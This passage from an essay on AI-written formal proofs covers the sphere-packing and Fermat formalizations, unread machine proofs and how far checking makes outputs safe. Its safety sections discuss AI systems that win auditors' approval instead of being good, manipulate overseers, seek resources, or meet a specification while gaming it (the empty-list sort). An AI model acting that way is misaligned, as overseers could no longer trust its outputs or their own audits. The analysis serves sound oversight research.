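A similar argument covers packings that are not lattices. The second half of the proof constructs a function for which this bound is exactly $\pi^4/384$. Viazovska built this function from modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions that number theorists study. A volunteer can work on either half without knowing the mathematics of the other, because the first doesn't use modular forms and the second doesn't involve balls.

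Formalizing Viazovska's proof changed it in small ways. The definition of her function contains integrals along paths in the complex plane, and on paper the exact paths don't matter. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues chose rectangular paths because Mathlib had the theorem they needed only for rectangles (*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, 2026). For the last step they used a more algebraic argument, which Seewoo Lee had found before joining the project. These changes made the proof fit the library but gave little new insight into packings. The benefits to people are easier to see. Hariharan wrote a master's thesis on the construction, other students joined, and Mathlib gained definitions that number theorists can use elsewhere.

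### Gauss finishes the proof

In autumn 2025 a start-up called Math, Inc. contributed some proofs by its AI model Gauss to the project and then went silent. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive told Hariharan that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional theorem. Hariharan and colleagues report that the work took five days and expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. A second pass cut the total to 60,000, and they found it interesting that the clean-up was harder than the proof.

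Gauss had worked from the human-written definitions and blueprint. One of the company's founders told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*) that for Viazovska's related theorem in 24 dimensions, Gauss received only the published paper and turned it into about 120,000 lines of code. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) says Gauss later shortened its own code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

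The participants found Gauss's code impressive but hard to build on. Some of its proofs run to hundreds of lines, and others prove facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. In the online thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), Chris Birkbeck, with help from another AI model, counted 161 new definitions. Most were abbreviations without the lemmas people would need to use them. In one case, Gauss had defined a quantity that Mathlib already contained in a more general form. When Hariharan and colleagues wrote their paper in the spring, they were still working out how closely the code followed the intended proof.

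Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls the formalization "on its own" nearly worthless, because nobody had doubted the theorem. The participants had wanted to understand Viazovska's work better and to build libraries for future projects. Avigad reports that the project leaders worried a grab for credit would remove any incentive to revise the code. Math, Inc. has since promised to work openly with the team to improve it. In the thread, David Renshaw proposed that experts write commentary on Gauss's proof, as chess players did for AlphaZero's games. People would then still have to work to understand the proof, as they would with any other opaque result.

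### Where the Fermat project stands

Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with £1 million in public money over five years. According to the college's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the funding runs until September 2029, and the project follows a modern route that Buzzard planned with Richard Taylor, whose work with Andrew Wiles completed the original proof.

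Anthropic finished formalizing the theorem first, using an older proof. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote the 13 million lines of code in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard compiled the code and confirmed the result. Compiling it on a 96-core machine took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

In *FLT*, a Xena post of 4 September 2026, Buzzard writes that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the achievement. He was already 99.9 percent sure of the theorem, and as far as he can tell the code follows the early literature and adds nothing. He does think it shows how soon machines could check current research, and he hopes they will expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down. That would mainly improve reliability, though readers would also benefit from knowing what a proof assumes.

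Buzzard's own project continues. He had promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write such a document. Some of this work was not logically necessary. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he says he spent most of 2025 on a theorem, known since the 1960s, about spaces of automorphic forms (relatives of modular forms). He could have assumed the theorem, but he wanted the main objects of the proof to be in Mathlib.

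It is unclear how much of Claude's version other mathematicians will be able to use. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the papers it is based on. He found no mathematical errors, but some intermediate results cover only the special curves needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A number theorist who wants the general version of such a result would have to prove the remaining cases.

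### Learning from the work and from the result

The sphere-packing and Fermat projects suggest that people learn more from formalizing a proof than from having a formal proof. Tao gave a reason for this in *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), an online thread about AI-written proofs. People who look for a proof try several strategies and learn from the failures, and some of this insight reaches the reader through their notation or the order of the argument. A machine's proof can pass every test without conveying any such insight. In the same thread, Joseph Myers argued that people who build a library come to share an understanding of why its definitions take the form they do. An AI might write many tidy proofs without ever pointing out that the definitions they rely on are awkward.

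Eric Vergo objected that an AI system can store every failed attempt, whereas people forget theirs. Tao agreed that such records can be valuable. When he worked with AlphaEvolve, he found its intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results. But someone still has to read the records and draw insight from them.

The evidence for all this is thin. Most of it is testimony from people who gave months or years to a project and have reason to think the time was well spent. Abandoned projects seldom publish retrospectives, so the available accounts mostly describe successes. There was also no control group. Hales might have simplified his proof just as much by writing a textbook, and Scholze might have noticed the role of convexity while teaching a course. The Jacobian counterexample had a formal proof within about a day, but people came to understand it through a blog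 post and a few papers.

Comparing the human and machine work on sphere packing doesn't solve this problem, because people had already spent two years explaining the proof to one another before Gauss was used. The main reports also don't measure understanding directly. Hales counts work-years and lines of code, Bolan and colleagues count implications, and Hariharan and colleagues list finished lemmas and remaining goals. None describes a test of whether participants could explain the whole proof, rebuild it or use its ideas elsewhere. The experiment with 300 students tested comprehension, but only of short textbook proofs that people had restructured by hand.

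### Does anyone have an overview?

A critic could say that blueprints worsen the problem by dividing the work so finely that nobody understands the whole, and the organisers partly agree. Bolan and colleagues write that one strength of the Equational Theories Project was that each contributor could work on a few implications without understanding anyone else's part. Flyspeck's teams in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi ended up with three slightly different libraries for handling lists, and Hales writes that the anarchy "was barely controlled".

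Dividing the work among many people does not by itself prevent anyone from understanding the whole proof, because someone has to write the blueprint. Hales understood his proof well enough to turn it into a book, and Viazovska could break hers into lemmas. Nobody could write the blueprint for the Equational Theories Project in advance, but it became the only complete record of the techniques contributors used.

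Scholze's experience also casts doubt on the idea that people had a full overview before formalization. He wrote that he could not keep all the objects in his head at once while looking for his proof, and he thought readers would have the same trouble. Lean helped by showing exactly what remained to be proved at each point. For an argument of that size, a graph of lemmas may be the best overview anyone can get.

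The critic's worry applies more strongly to Gauss's proof in 24 dimensions and to Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem, since no person had to plan either of them lemma by lemma. But both systems started from papers that people had written and others had studied. If a restricted AI found a long proof from axioms alone, there would be no such paper, and somebody would have to work out the blueprint from the finished proof.

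## What is gained and lost by leaving outputs unreadable

Working out a blueprint from a machine's finished proof could take skilled people months or years. Developers could spare them much of that work by training the machine to write for its readers, but it would then learn about those readers, which the designers of restricted AI want to avoid. One argument for keeping the system from learning about its readers, even if this makes its proofs harder to read, is that people can put more trust in their own judgement of its work.

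### The independent audit

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers think they have solved the safety problems but are not certain. They run the AI in isolation on data from a made-up city, then from stranger ones to see whether it still works well. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the real city should build one.

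Kumar and Garrabrant say they would trust the design more readily if the system had no human model. The auditors rely on human judgement, which is what a human model predicts. A system that uses one will produce designs that are partly good and partly suited to winning approval, and the auditors have no separate measure of quality to tell the difference. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests. A high score is then weaker evidence that the student knows the subject than it would be if the student had studied the subject itself.

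Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. Let $G$ mean that a design is good and $L$ that it looks good to the auditors. Then

$$P(G \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(L \mid G)\,P(G) + P(L \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

The first three rows of this table are invented for illustration, and the last follows from them:

| | No human model | Human model |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that are good | 60% | 60% |
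| Good designs that look good | 80% | 95% |
| Bad designs that look good | 10% | 70% |
| Good designs among those that look good | 92% | 67% |

The audit passes 48 good designs and 4 bad ones out of 100 from the system without a human model. It passes 57 good designs and 28 bad ones out of 100 from the other system, so passing raises the chance that a design from that system is good only from 60 to 67 percent.

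A human model might also improve the designs, since transit systems serve passengers. In this example, it would need to raise the share of good designs from 60 to about 90 percent before an approved design deserved the same trust. The argument doesn't rule that out, since it concerns how much a favourable judgement proves, not which system produces better designs.

Auditors can approve only designs they can follow, so they reject more good designs when the designs are unreadable. Suppose they recognise only 20 percent of the good designs from the system that lacks information about its auditors, and mistake 2.5 percent of the bad ones for good. Of 100 designs, they approve 12 good ones and 1 bad one. An approved design is as trustworthy as before, but the auditors have rejected 48 good designs. The gain therefore comes from the system's lack of information about its auditors, and unreadability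 is one of the drawbacks. Fixed limits on vocabulary and size might recover some of the lost designs without giving the system much information about what wins approval.

The gain is also smaller for formal proofs. Whether a kernel accepts a proof is already independent of what people like, so the argument applies only to the parts people still judge, such as whether the formal statement means what they intended.

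Kumar and Garrabrant add an important qualification. When auditors find a flaw, the developers will probably reject the design, debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the auditors fail to notice, even if no version knows anything about people. In the invented example, a bad design passes 10 percent of the time. If ten versions in a row each produce a bad design, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

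$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much weaker than the pressure from a human model, which acts inside the system and far more often. That seems right for a dozen rounds of debugging, but their comparison is less reassuring if a company goes through hundreds of versions and shows the auditors only the last few.

### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

When Garrabrant and Rohin Shah discussed human models in 2021, Shah agreed that a system with little knowledge of people would be less likely to manipulate them. But he objected that developers would have to give up a good deal of human oversight to keep it ignorant, because the feedback that corrects a system's reasoning also teaches it about people.

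Garrabrant acknowledged that a system that has to discover for itself how to reason about physics may reason in ways that people find alien and hard to inspect. He weighed this drawback against his worry that overseers could not tell helpful uses of a human model from manipulative ones. He was unsure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to study both.

Shah was more hopeful about human oversight, which for him included training on deliberately difficult cases, looking inside the network for signs of deception, and testing what the system would have done in other circumstances. He guessed that a plan based on such oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoided human models.

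He also worried about restricted systems becoming more capable. A system only somewhat smarter than people might be fairly safe, since it would need to know something about people to trick them. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on restricted systems forever. He imagined using them for a limited time, perhaps to invent technology such as detailed brain scanning that would help with the rest of the problem.

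Shah is right only if overseers can recognise bad reasoning in a system that may be cleverer than they are, and if what the system learns about them does not help it hide that reasoning. Garrabrant's larger hope requires restricted systems that are powerful enough to matter and stay ignorant of people, and a way to turn their results into a better future. He gave this only a small probability.

Garrabrant's case for more research requires only that oversight has a serious chance of failing and that few people are working on the alternative. In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant reported that nearly all practical safety research assumed some use of human models, while work without them was mostly theoretical. So even if Shah is right about which plan is more likely to succeed, Garrabrant could still be right about where one more researcher would do the most good.

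### What readers do for a proof

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against a movement to prove computer programs correct by formal methods. Mathematicians, they said, come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, criticised it, generalised it and used it in their own work, not just because a formal derivation exists. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies the same argument to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. These offered full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts.

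Readers notice when a statement is wrong or means something unintended. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

$$V - E + F = 2$$

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Euler had no definition that excluded such shapes. Mathematicians spent about a century finding counterexamples and arguing over definitions before they settled which solids Euler's formula describes.

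The example only partly supports DeMillo and Lipton. If Euler had used a definition that included the hollow cube, a proof assistant would have rejected his proof, because no valid proof exists for that definition. But it would have accepted a definition that included only boxes. Readers are most useful for catching this second kind of mistake, where the theorem is true but isn't the one people wanted.

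DeMillo and Lipton's argument against the checkers is weaker. They list the language model that wrote a proof among the things a user has to trust, although the kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it. They also claim that nanoda failed to reject July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of shared blind spots, but the two checkers had unrelated bugs.

People who understand a proof can adapt its method to new problems and teach it to students. A verified proof that nobody can read doesn't allow this, but its result can still be used. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and anyone who accepts an unreadable proof of the hypothesis can drop that condition. DeMillo and Lipton consider unreadable proofs practically useless because they convey only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They object that nobody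 goes through the literature deleting such conditions, but people can do so for a single theorem when they need it.

A result that nobody understands is harder to repair. Bessis points out in *The fall of the theorem economy* that published mathematics is full of errors, but that mathematicians can usually contain and fix them because the underlying idea is roughly right. For example, Hales and his colleagues corrected hundreds of small mistakes in the proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the theorem still held. Someone who finds a gap in an unreadable proof has no underlying idea to work from and can only ask a machine to try again.

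DeMillo and Lipton suggest that, as a test, AI companies choose one important result and send someone to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the speaker would only have to defend the definitions and answer the audience's questions. The talk would quickly show whether anyone understands the proof, but it would not establish that the proof is correct, for which Lean is better.

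### The Fields medallists' declaration

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the velocity in a solution can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that about 10,000 software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It consisted of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and shortly after its release nobody had publicly said they had read it all.

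Mathematicians can still explain some results they obtain with AI assistance. In August, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge obtained a related result this way, and Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Terence Tao in half an hour by phone.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explained that they had skipped a longer consultation because they thought the matter urgent. In the declaration, the medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but say that AI companies harm mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

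The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 summarises the declaration's reasons in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Famous problems matter as landmarks because a solution usually brings a new idea. Mathematicians then lecture on the idea, discuss it and simplify it until it can go into a textbook, which sometimes takes decades. Rushed announcements leave too little time to extract the idea and credit earlier work. Another concern is training, since teachers set problems mainly so that students develop the ability to do research. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

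Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example of what people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about the age of 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the differences between cubes:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He discovered that $n$th powers always end in a constant row, equal to $n!$ (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$). He got no closer to Fermat, but when he later studied the subject, he understood it much better because he had played with it.

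Even so, Gowers did not sign the letter. He writes that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others have the opposite priorities. He thinks both attitudes are good for the subject and feared that the letter would make the first seem wrong. The disagreement is about what mathematicians should value most. An unreadable proof would still disappoint many problem-solvers, because they use the ideas in one solution to find the next.

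### A layer of unread mathematics

Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, had anticipated much of this argument in the spring. He thinks his profession is partly to blame for the problem because it gave its highest rewards for proving theorems, though finding the right concepts was often harder and more valuable. This worked as long as nobody could prove a major theorem without new concepts. If AI can, then proving a major theorem is no longer evidence that anyone has had a new idea.

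He expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which people can read and build on, and what he calls "Mathslop", a library of results known to be correct through proofs that no human has understood. He concedes that unread proofs may be valuable, but argues that they don't add to the shared body of mathematics in a way that helps people develop it further. Someone first has to turn each one-off formal proof into general definitions and lemmas that fit the rest of Mathlib, a process the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls canonization.

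Bessis doubts that people will have much incentive to do this work once the credit has gone to a machine. He recalls announcing a theorem at the bottom of the last slide of a talk and never writing down the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would write it, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the reward for doing so.

The events of the summer only partly support this fear. After an AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture and Erdős's unit distance conjecture, prominent mathematicians still spent weeks explaining both results. But those problems were famous, and their solutions were short or fairly compact. Mathematicians are far less likely to do the same for hundreds of papers released on one day.

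Proofs and Prompts also published responses from two critics of the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully absorbed, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over thousands of pages. Nguyen sees formally verified machine proofs as another tool. He also thinks truth is worth having for its own sake, and compares the loss of old skills to what happened when satellite navigation made longitude easy to find.

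The comparison with the classification is only partly apt, because people wrote each piece of that proof and could explain it to others. Nobody may be able to explain a machine's proof. The navigation example works best for people who need only the answer. An engineer who wants a reliable bound may need only that, but the signatories of the declaration need more.

The other critic, M. Levent Doğan, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain poor at the rest of mathematics. One of the 2026 Fields medallists seems to share this doubt. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, the medallist predicted in a prize lecture that AI would soon propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

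If so, proofs may stay unread only until a machine can explain them. There is some evidence for this, since Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric reading of the Jacobian counterexample the day after it was announced. But in the spring, Bessis rated leading models' ability to canonize formal proofs at barely above zero. Better explanations also might not resolve a worry of Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, who told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of understanding.

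A test proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, which *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* describes, bears directly on restricted AI. He would give a prover no outside data or theory and ask it whether a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan is true. The conjecture concerns the numbers $\tau(n)$ obtained by multiplying out

$$x(1-x)^{24}(1-x^2)^{24}(1-x^3)^{24}\cdots = x - 24x^2 + 252x^3 - \cdots$$

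where $\tau(n)$ is the coefficient of $x^n$. It states that $|\tau(p)| \le 2p^{11/2}$ for every prime $p$. For $p = 2$, for example, the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 90.5. Pierre Deligne completed a proof in 1974, using a large body of modern theory.

Sarnak predicts that the prover would fail, because proofs like Deligne's depend on theories, which also allow mathematicians to understand and communicate ideas. If he is right, a restricted AI could prove such theorems only by developing its own theories, and people could learn from them, though perhaps in an unfamiliar language. Otherwise, people could learn that many statements they care about are true but not why.

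### Losses to safety

Unreadable outputs reduce safety when people have to supervise a system or act on its results, but an unreadable proof about sphere packing puts nobody in danger. The losses include the oversight that Shah wanted to keep and the chance that a reader will notice a mistaken specification before anyone relies on it.

In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026), a mathematician at the University of Sydney, describes how society could slowly lose the people who can judge whether a formal statement captures the real problem. Park says that training them takes 10 to 15 years. If universities and governments conclude that machines have made human understanding unnecessary, they may stop paying for this training and later find nobody able to investigate a failure. West Virginia University voted in 2023 to end its graduate programmes in mathematics, though to close a budget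 deficit and not because of AI.

Park proposes public offices in which mathematicians would examine machine reasoning used in infrastructure, medicine and finance, much as air-safety investigators examine crashes. He also wants institutes to fund "comprehension residencies", which would pay people to explain a major machine proof instead of publishing a new result. As a pure mathematician, Park has an obvious interest in these proposals, and auditing a bridge or a drug also takes other kinds of expertise. But people who can read a specification critically are needed whether or not his wider claims about mathematical culture are right.

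The two kinds of loss can be greatest for different problems. Bessis thinks it would be entirely rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power sooner, even if people had to wait a century or two to understand the solution. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis, where the main purpose of a proof is understanding. But people would use the plasma result to build a reactor, so misunderstanding it could cause physical damage, while an unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis would mostly disappoint mathematicians.

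Using a second AI to explain outputs would also be safer in mathematics than in engineering. If an AI that models its readers gives a misleading account of a formal proof, the theorem is still true and the kernel can confirm it again. A transit design has no equivalent check, so if such an AI presents the design to the auditors, it may make a bad design look good. Their approval would then be little better evidence of the design's quality than if the designer itself had modelled them.

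## Is checking enough for safe use?

A misleading account of a proof does less damage than a misleading account of a transit system, because people do different things with the two. How far a certificate makes an output safe also depends on what people do with it. Outputs fall into three kinds:

| Output | Example | What a certificate guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem that someone believes | The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people think it means |
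| An artefact whose specification covers everything that matters | A sorting routine | The routine always meets the specification | Whether the specification really covers everything |
| An artefact whose effects run through a world that no specification covers | A drug | The molecule does what its designers want in a mathematical model | What it does to patients |

Sorting shows how a specification can be complete, and how easily it can fail to be. Suppose that it requires only that the output be in ascending order. This Lean program meets it:

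```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
```

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For any input, only one list meets both conditions, so a program with a proof of both is correct even if a restricted AI wrote it and nobody can follow the code.

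The two conditions don't cover running time. For most users a slow routine is only a nuisance, but in software that handles secret keys, an attacker can sometimes learn about the keys from how long a calculation takes. The specification for that use would also need a condition on running time, even though the first two may be enough for other uses of the same routine.

Nobody can write down everything that matters about a drug. Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In a trial of about 15,000 patients, it raised HDL by about 72 percent and lowered LDL, the "bad" kind, by about 25 percent. It also raised patients' blood pressure. Pfizer abandoned the drug in December 2006, after 93 of the patients who took it died, compared with 59 in the comparison group. A proof that torcetrapib would change cholesterol as intended could have been correct without revealing the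 danger.

### What a person must still read

Theorems require the least from a human reader. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten research problems. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalized them in Lean.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) measured how much of this a person has to read. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes. The formal statements, which OpenAI put in separate files, take up 55.6 kilobytes, or one byte for every 379 bytes of proof.

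This reading task is short but difficult. The statement files contain 38 theorems and 218 definitions of their own. The file on the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that matters for encryption, has 40 definitions, including its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning. Mathlib's definitions are safer where they exist, because many people have used them and noticed mistakes. OpenAI records the review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this doesn't prove that no person read the statements.

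Small differences in wording can change what a proof establishes. Flyspeck's formal statement of the Kepler conjecture lets the constant $c$ depend on the packing. In 2017 Nadja Scharf pointed out that the intended statement has one constant for all packings. The only difference is that the formal statement puts "there is a constant" after "for every packing" instead of before it. This weaker version is still enough to bound the density of each packing, but somebody has to work that out, because the kernel accepts either version if it has a valid proof.

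Kallel and El Louadi argue that cheap proofs make this reading the bottleneck. Suppose that a laboratory spends $B$ dollars a month on proofs at $g$ dollars each, and that experts have $H$ hours a month for reading statements, which take $a$ hours each. The number of unread statements then grows each month by

$$\frac{B}{g} - \frac{H}{a}$$

Suppose the laboratory has \$100,000 and 100 hours of expert time a month, and each result costs $g$ = \$2,000 to produce and takes $a$ = 20 hours to read. It then produces 50 results a month, and the experts read five. Better provers reduce $g$ but not $a$. Statements that use library definitions would reduce $a$, and Kallel and El Louadi recommend them for that reason.

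### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results was a counterexample to a conjecture that the mathematician Alain Connes made around 1980. The conjecture concerns groups, which are sets with a well-behaved operation for combining elements. Every group has a von Neumann algebra, a larger structure built from it, and different groups can have the same one. For example, the hours on a four-hour clock form a group under addition. The settings of two on/off switches also form a group, if you combine two settings by starting with both switches off and flipping each switch once for every setting in which it is on. These groups differ, because any switch setting combined with itself gives "off, off", while on the clock 1 + 1 = 2 rather than 0. But they have the same von Neumann algebra, because when a group's elements can be combined in any order, the algebra depends only on the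 number of elements, and both groups have four.

Connes conjectured that this cannot happen to groups that meet two conditions:

- They have infinite conjugacy classes (ICC), which means that for every element $g$ except the identity, $hgh^{-1}$ takes infinitely many values as $h$ varies.
- They have property (T). Roughly, if such a group acts by rotations on a space and barely moves some vectors, it leaves some nonzero vector exactly where it is.

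The clock and the switches fail the ICC condition because $hgh^{-1}$ is always $g$. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains that OpenAI's construction places a similar difference inside much larger groups. Only one of the two groups contains elements of order four, like the 1 on the clock.

J. L. Nielsen published a critique the next day. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026) reports that Nielsen traced 37,000 lines of Lean code and concluded that one of the groups meets neither condition. Nielsen suggested that the code might define property (T) wrongly, prove it for only part of the group, or describe a different group from the one in the manuscript. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique. Others found an apparent error in its group theory and questioned whether a person had written it.

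Nielsen had also written the objections in Lean, so both sides had proofs that Lean accepted. Unless Lean is inconsistent, two such proofs cannot contradict each other, so they must be about different groups or use different definitions, and someone has to read the statements to find out which.

Kallel and El Louadi read OpenAI's statement, which includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. They nevertheless say the statement alone cannot settle the dispute, because the dispute is about whether the lemmas used to prove the condition apply to the groups OpenAI constructed. This seems mistaken. If a lemma covered only some elements of a group, the kernel would reject a proof that applied it to all of them, so a reader who accepts the definitions doesn't have to trace the lemmas.

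Nielsen's suggestion about property (T) does need a reader. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes, and Kallel and El Louadi noticed that OpenAI's definition tests a group only on spaces in the group's own universe. This restriction is harmless for a countable group. If any space violates the property, a sequence of its vectors, together with their images under the group, spans a smaller space that also violates it, and Lean's lowest universe contains a copy of every space that small. An expert can determine in a few minutes whether the restriction matters, but no kernel flags it.

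The conjecture turned out to be false regardless of who was right about OpenAI's code. Zhou had assembled a preliminary proof by 27 July, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, that uses a different pair of groups. Another pair appears in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website. Parts of that paper are easy to check by hand. Its simpler group combines shifts by whole numbers with certain 4 × 4 matrices. The matrix $-I$, which reverses every vector, commutes with all the other matrices and so seems to threaten the ICC condition. But conjugating by a shift $m$ gives

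$$(v, -I) \mapsto (v + 2m, -I)$$

and there are infinitely many choices of $m$.

MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, now lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI (Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*). OpenAI had proved a stronger result than Zhou's by giving an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that by 10 September one chapter review had found that argument sound, but nobody had independently reproduced the infinite family. Three days later, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing Nielsen's abstract, with its claim that "The conjecture remains open".

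Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a false alarm about another of the ten results. A reviewer reported an error in a formula about the probability of failure. Software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF, which changed the symbol's meaning from failure to success. People who check statements therefore need to read the original files.

### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof of a program's correctness always leaves something for people to judge. A proof establishes relations between formal objects, so it can show that a program adds numbers correctly on an abstract machine, but whether a particular computer behaves like that machine is a question about the physical world. Intel's Pentium chip, for example, had a flaw that made it get some divisions wrong, so a program proved correct could still give wrong answers when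 run on it.

Kallel and El Louadi apply the same argument to conjectures. Let $Q$ be the question mathematicians have in mind and $S$ the formal statement. A proof that $S$ matches $Q$ would need a formal version of $Q$, $Q'$. Someone would then have to decide whether $Q'$ matches $Q$, which is the original problem again. The process ends only when a person judges that some formal sentence means what they intended.

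The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the judgement has to be difficult. A proof that a local definition is equivalent to one in Mathlib lets the reader rely on Mathlib's version. A prover can also test a definition on known cases. For example, the group of integers under addition does not have property (T), while the group of 3 × 3 integer matrices with determinant 1 does. A definition that gets either case wrong is incorrect. Passing such tests rules out some errors but doesn't prove that a definition is correct.

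### Yudkowsky's argument

The gap between a formal object and the world is much wider for drugs and machines than for theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that people cannot make a powerful AI's plans safe by checking them:

1. A powerful AI considers options that people would not think of, and they cannot foresee all the consequences of its outputs.
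2. The outputs have their real effects only after passing through the physical world, which people do not fully understand.
3. If a plan achieves something that people could not already do, it relies on facts they do not know. Their own knowledge is then not enough to work out everything the plan will do.
4. If people can foresee every effect of an AI's actions, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain.

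Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with "pivotal" acts, which would prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He concluded that human checking is not enough to make an output safe to use if the output is strong enough for such an act.

His example is an air conditioner. People in the 13th century could look at every part of a correct design and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on laws about heat and pressure that they did not know.

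Even understanding a design does not guarantee that it is safe to use. Engineers in the 1930s understood their cooling machines well, and they adopted refrigerants called CFCs because these did not burn or poison people. They could have proved that their machines met every requirement they had thought of, but those requirements did not include protecting the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy it.

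Yudkowsky also rejects the fallback of building only weak systems. He says that a sponge is "very passively safe" but does not stop another laboratory from building something dangerous six months later. The same objection applies to a theorem prover unless people can do something important with its theorems. Garrabrant hoped to use restricted AI to develop technology that helps with the rest of the problem. This requires an AI that is capable enough to be useful and whose plans people can check.

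### Christiano's reply and Wentworth's doubts

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was probably wrong, because in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In the discussion that followed, he pointed out that recognising a good paper is easier than writing one, and testing a new computer chip is easier than building it. He also denied that any single act has to be pivotal, since AI systems could reduce the danger through many contributions to safety research. A modest contribution is presumably easier to check than a plan to transform the world.

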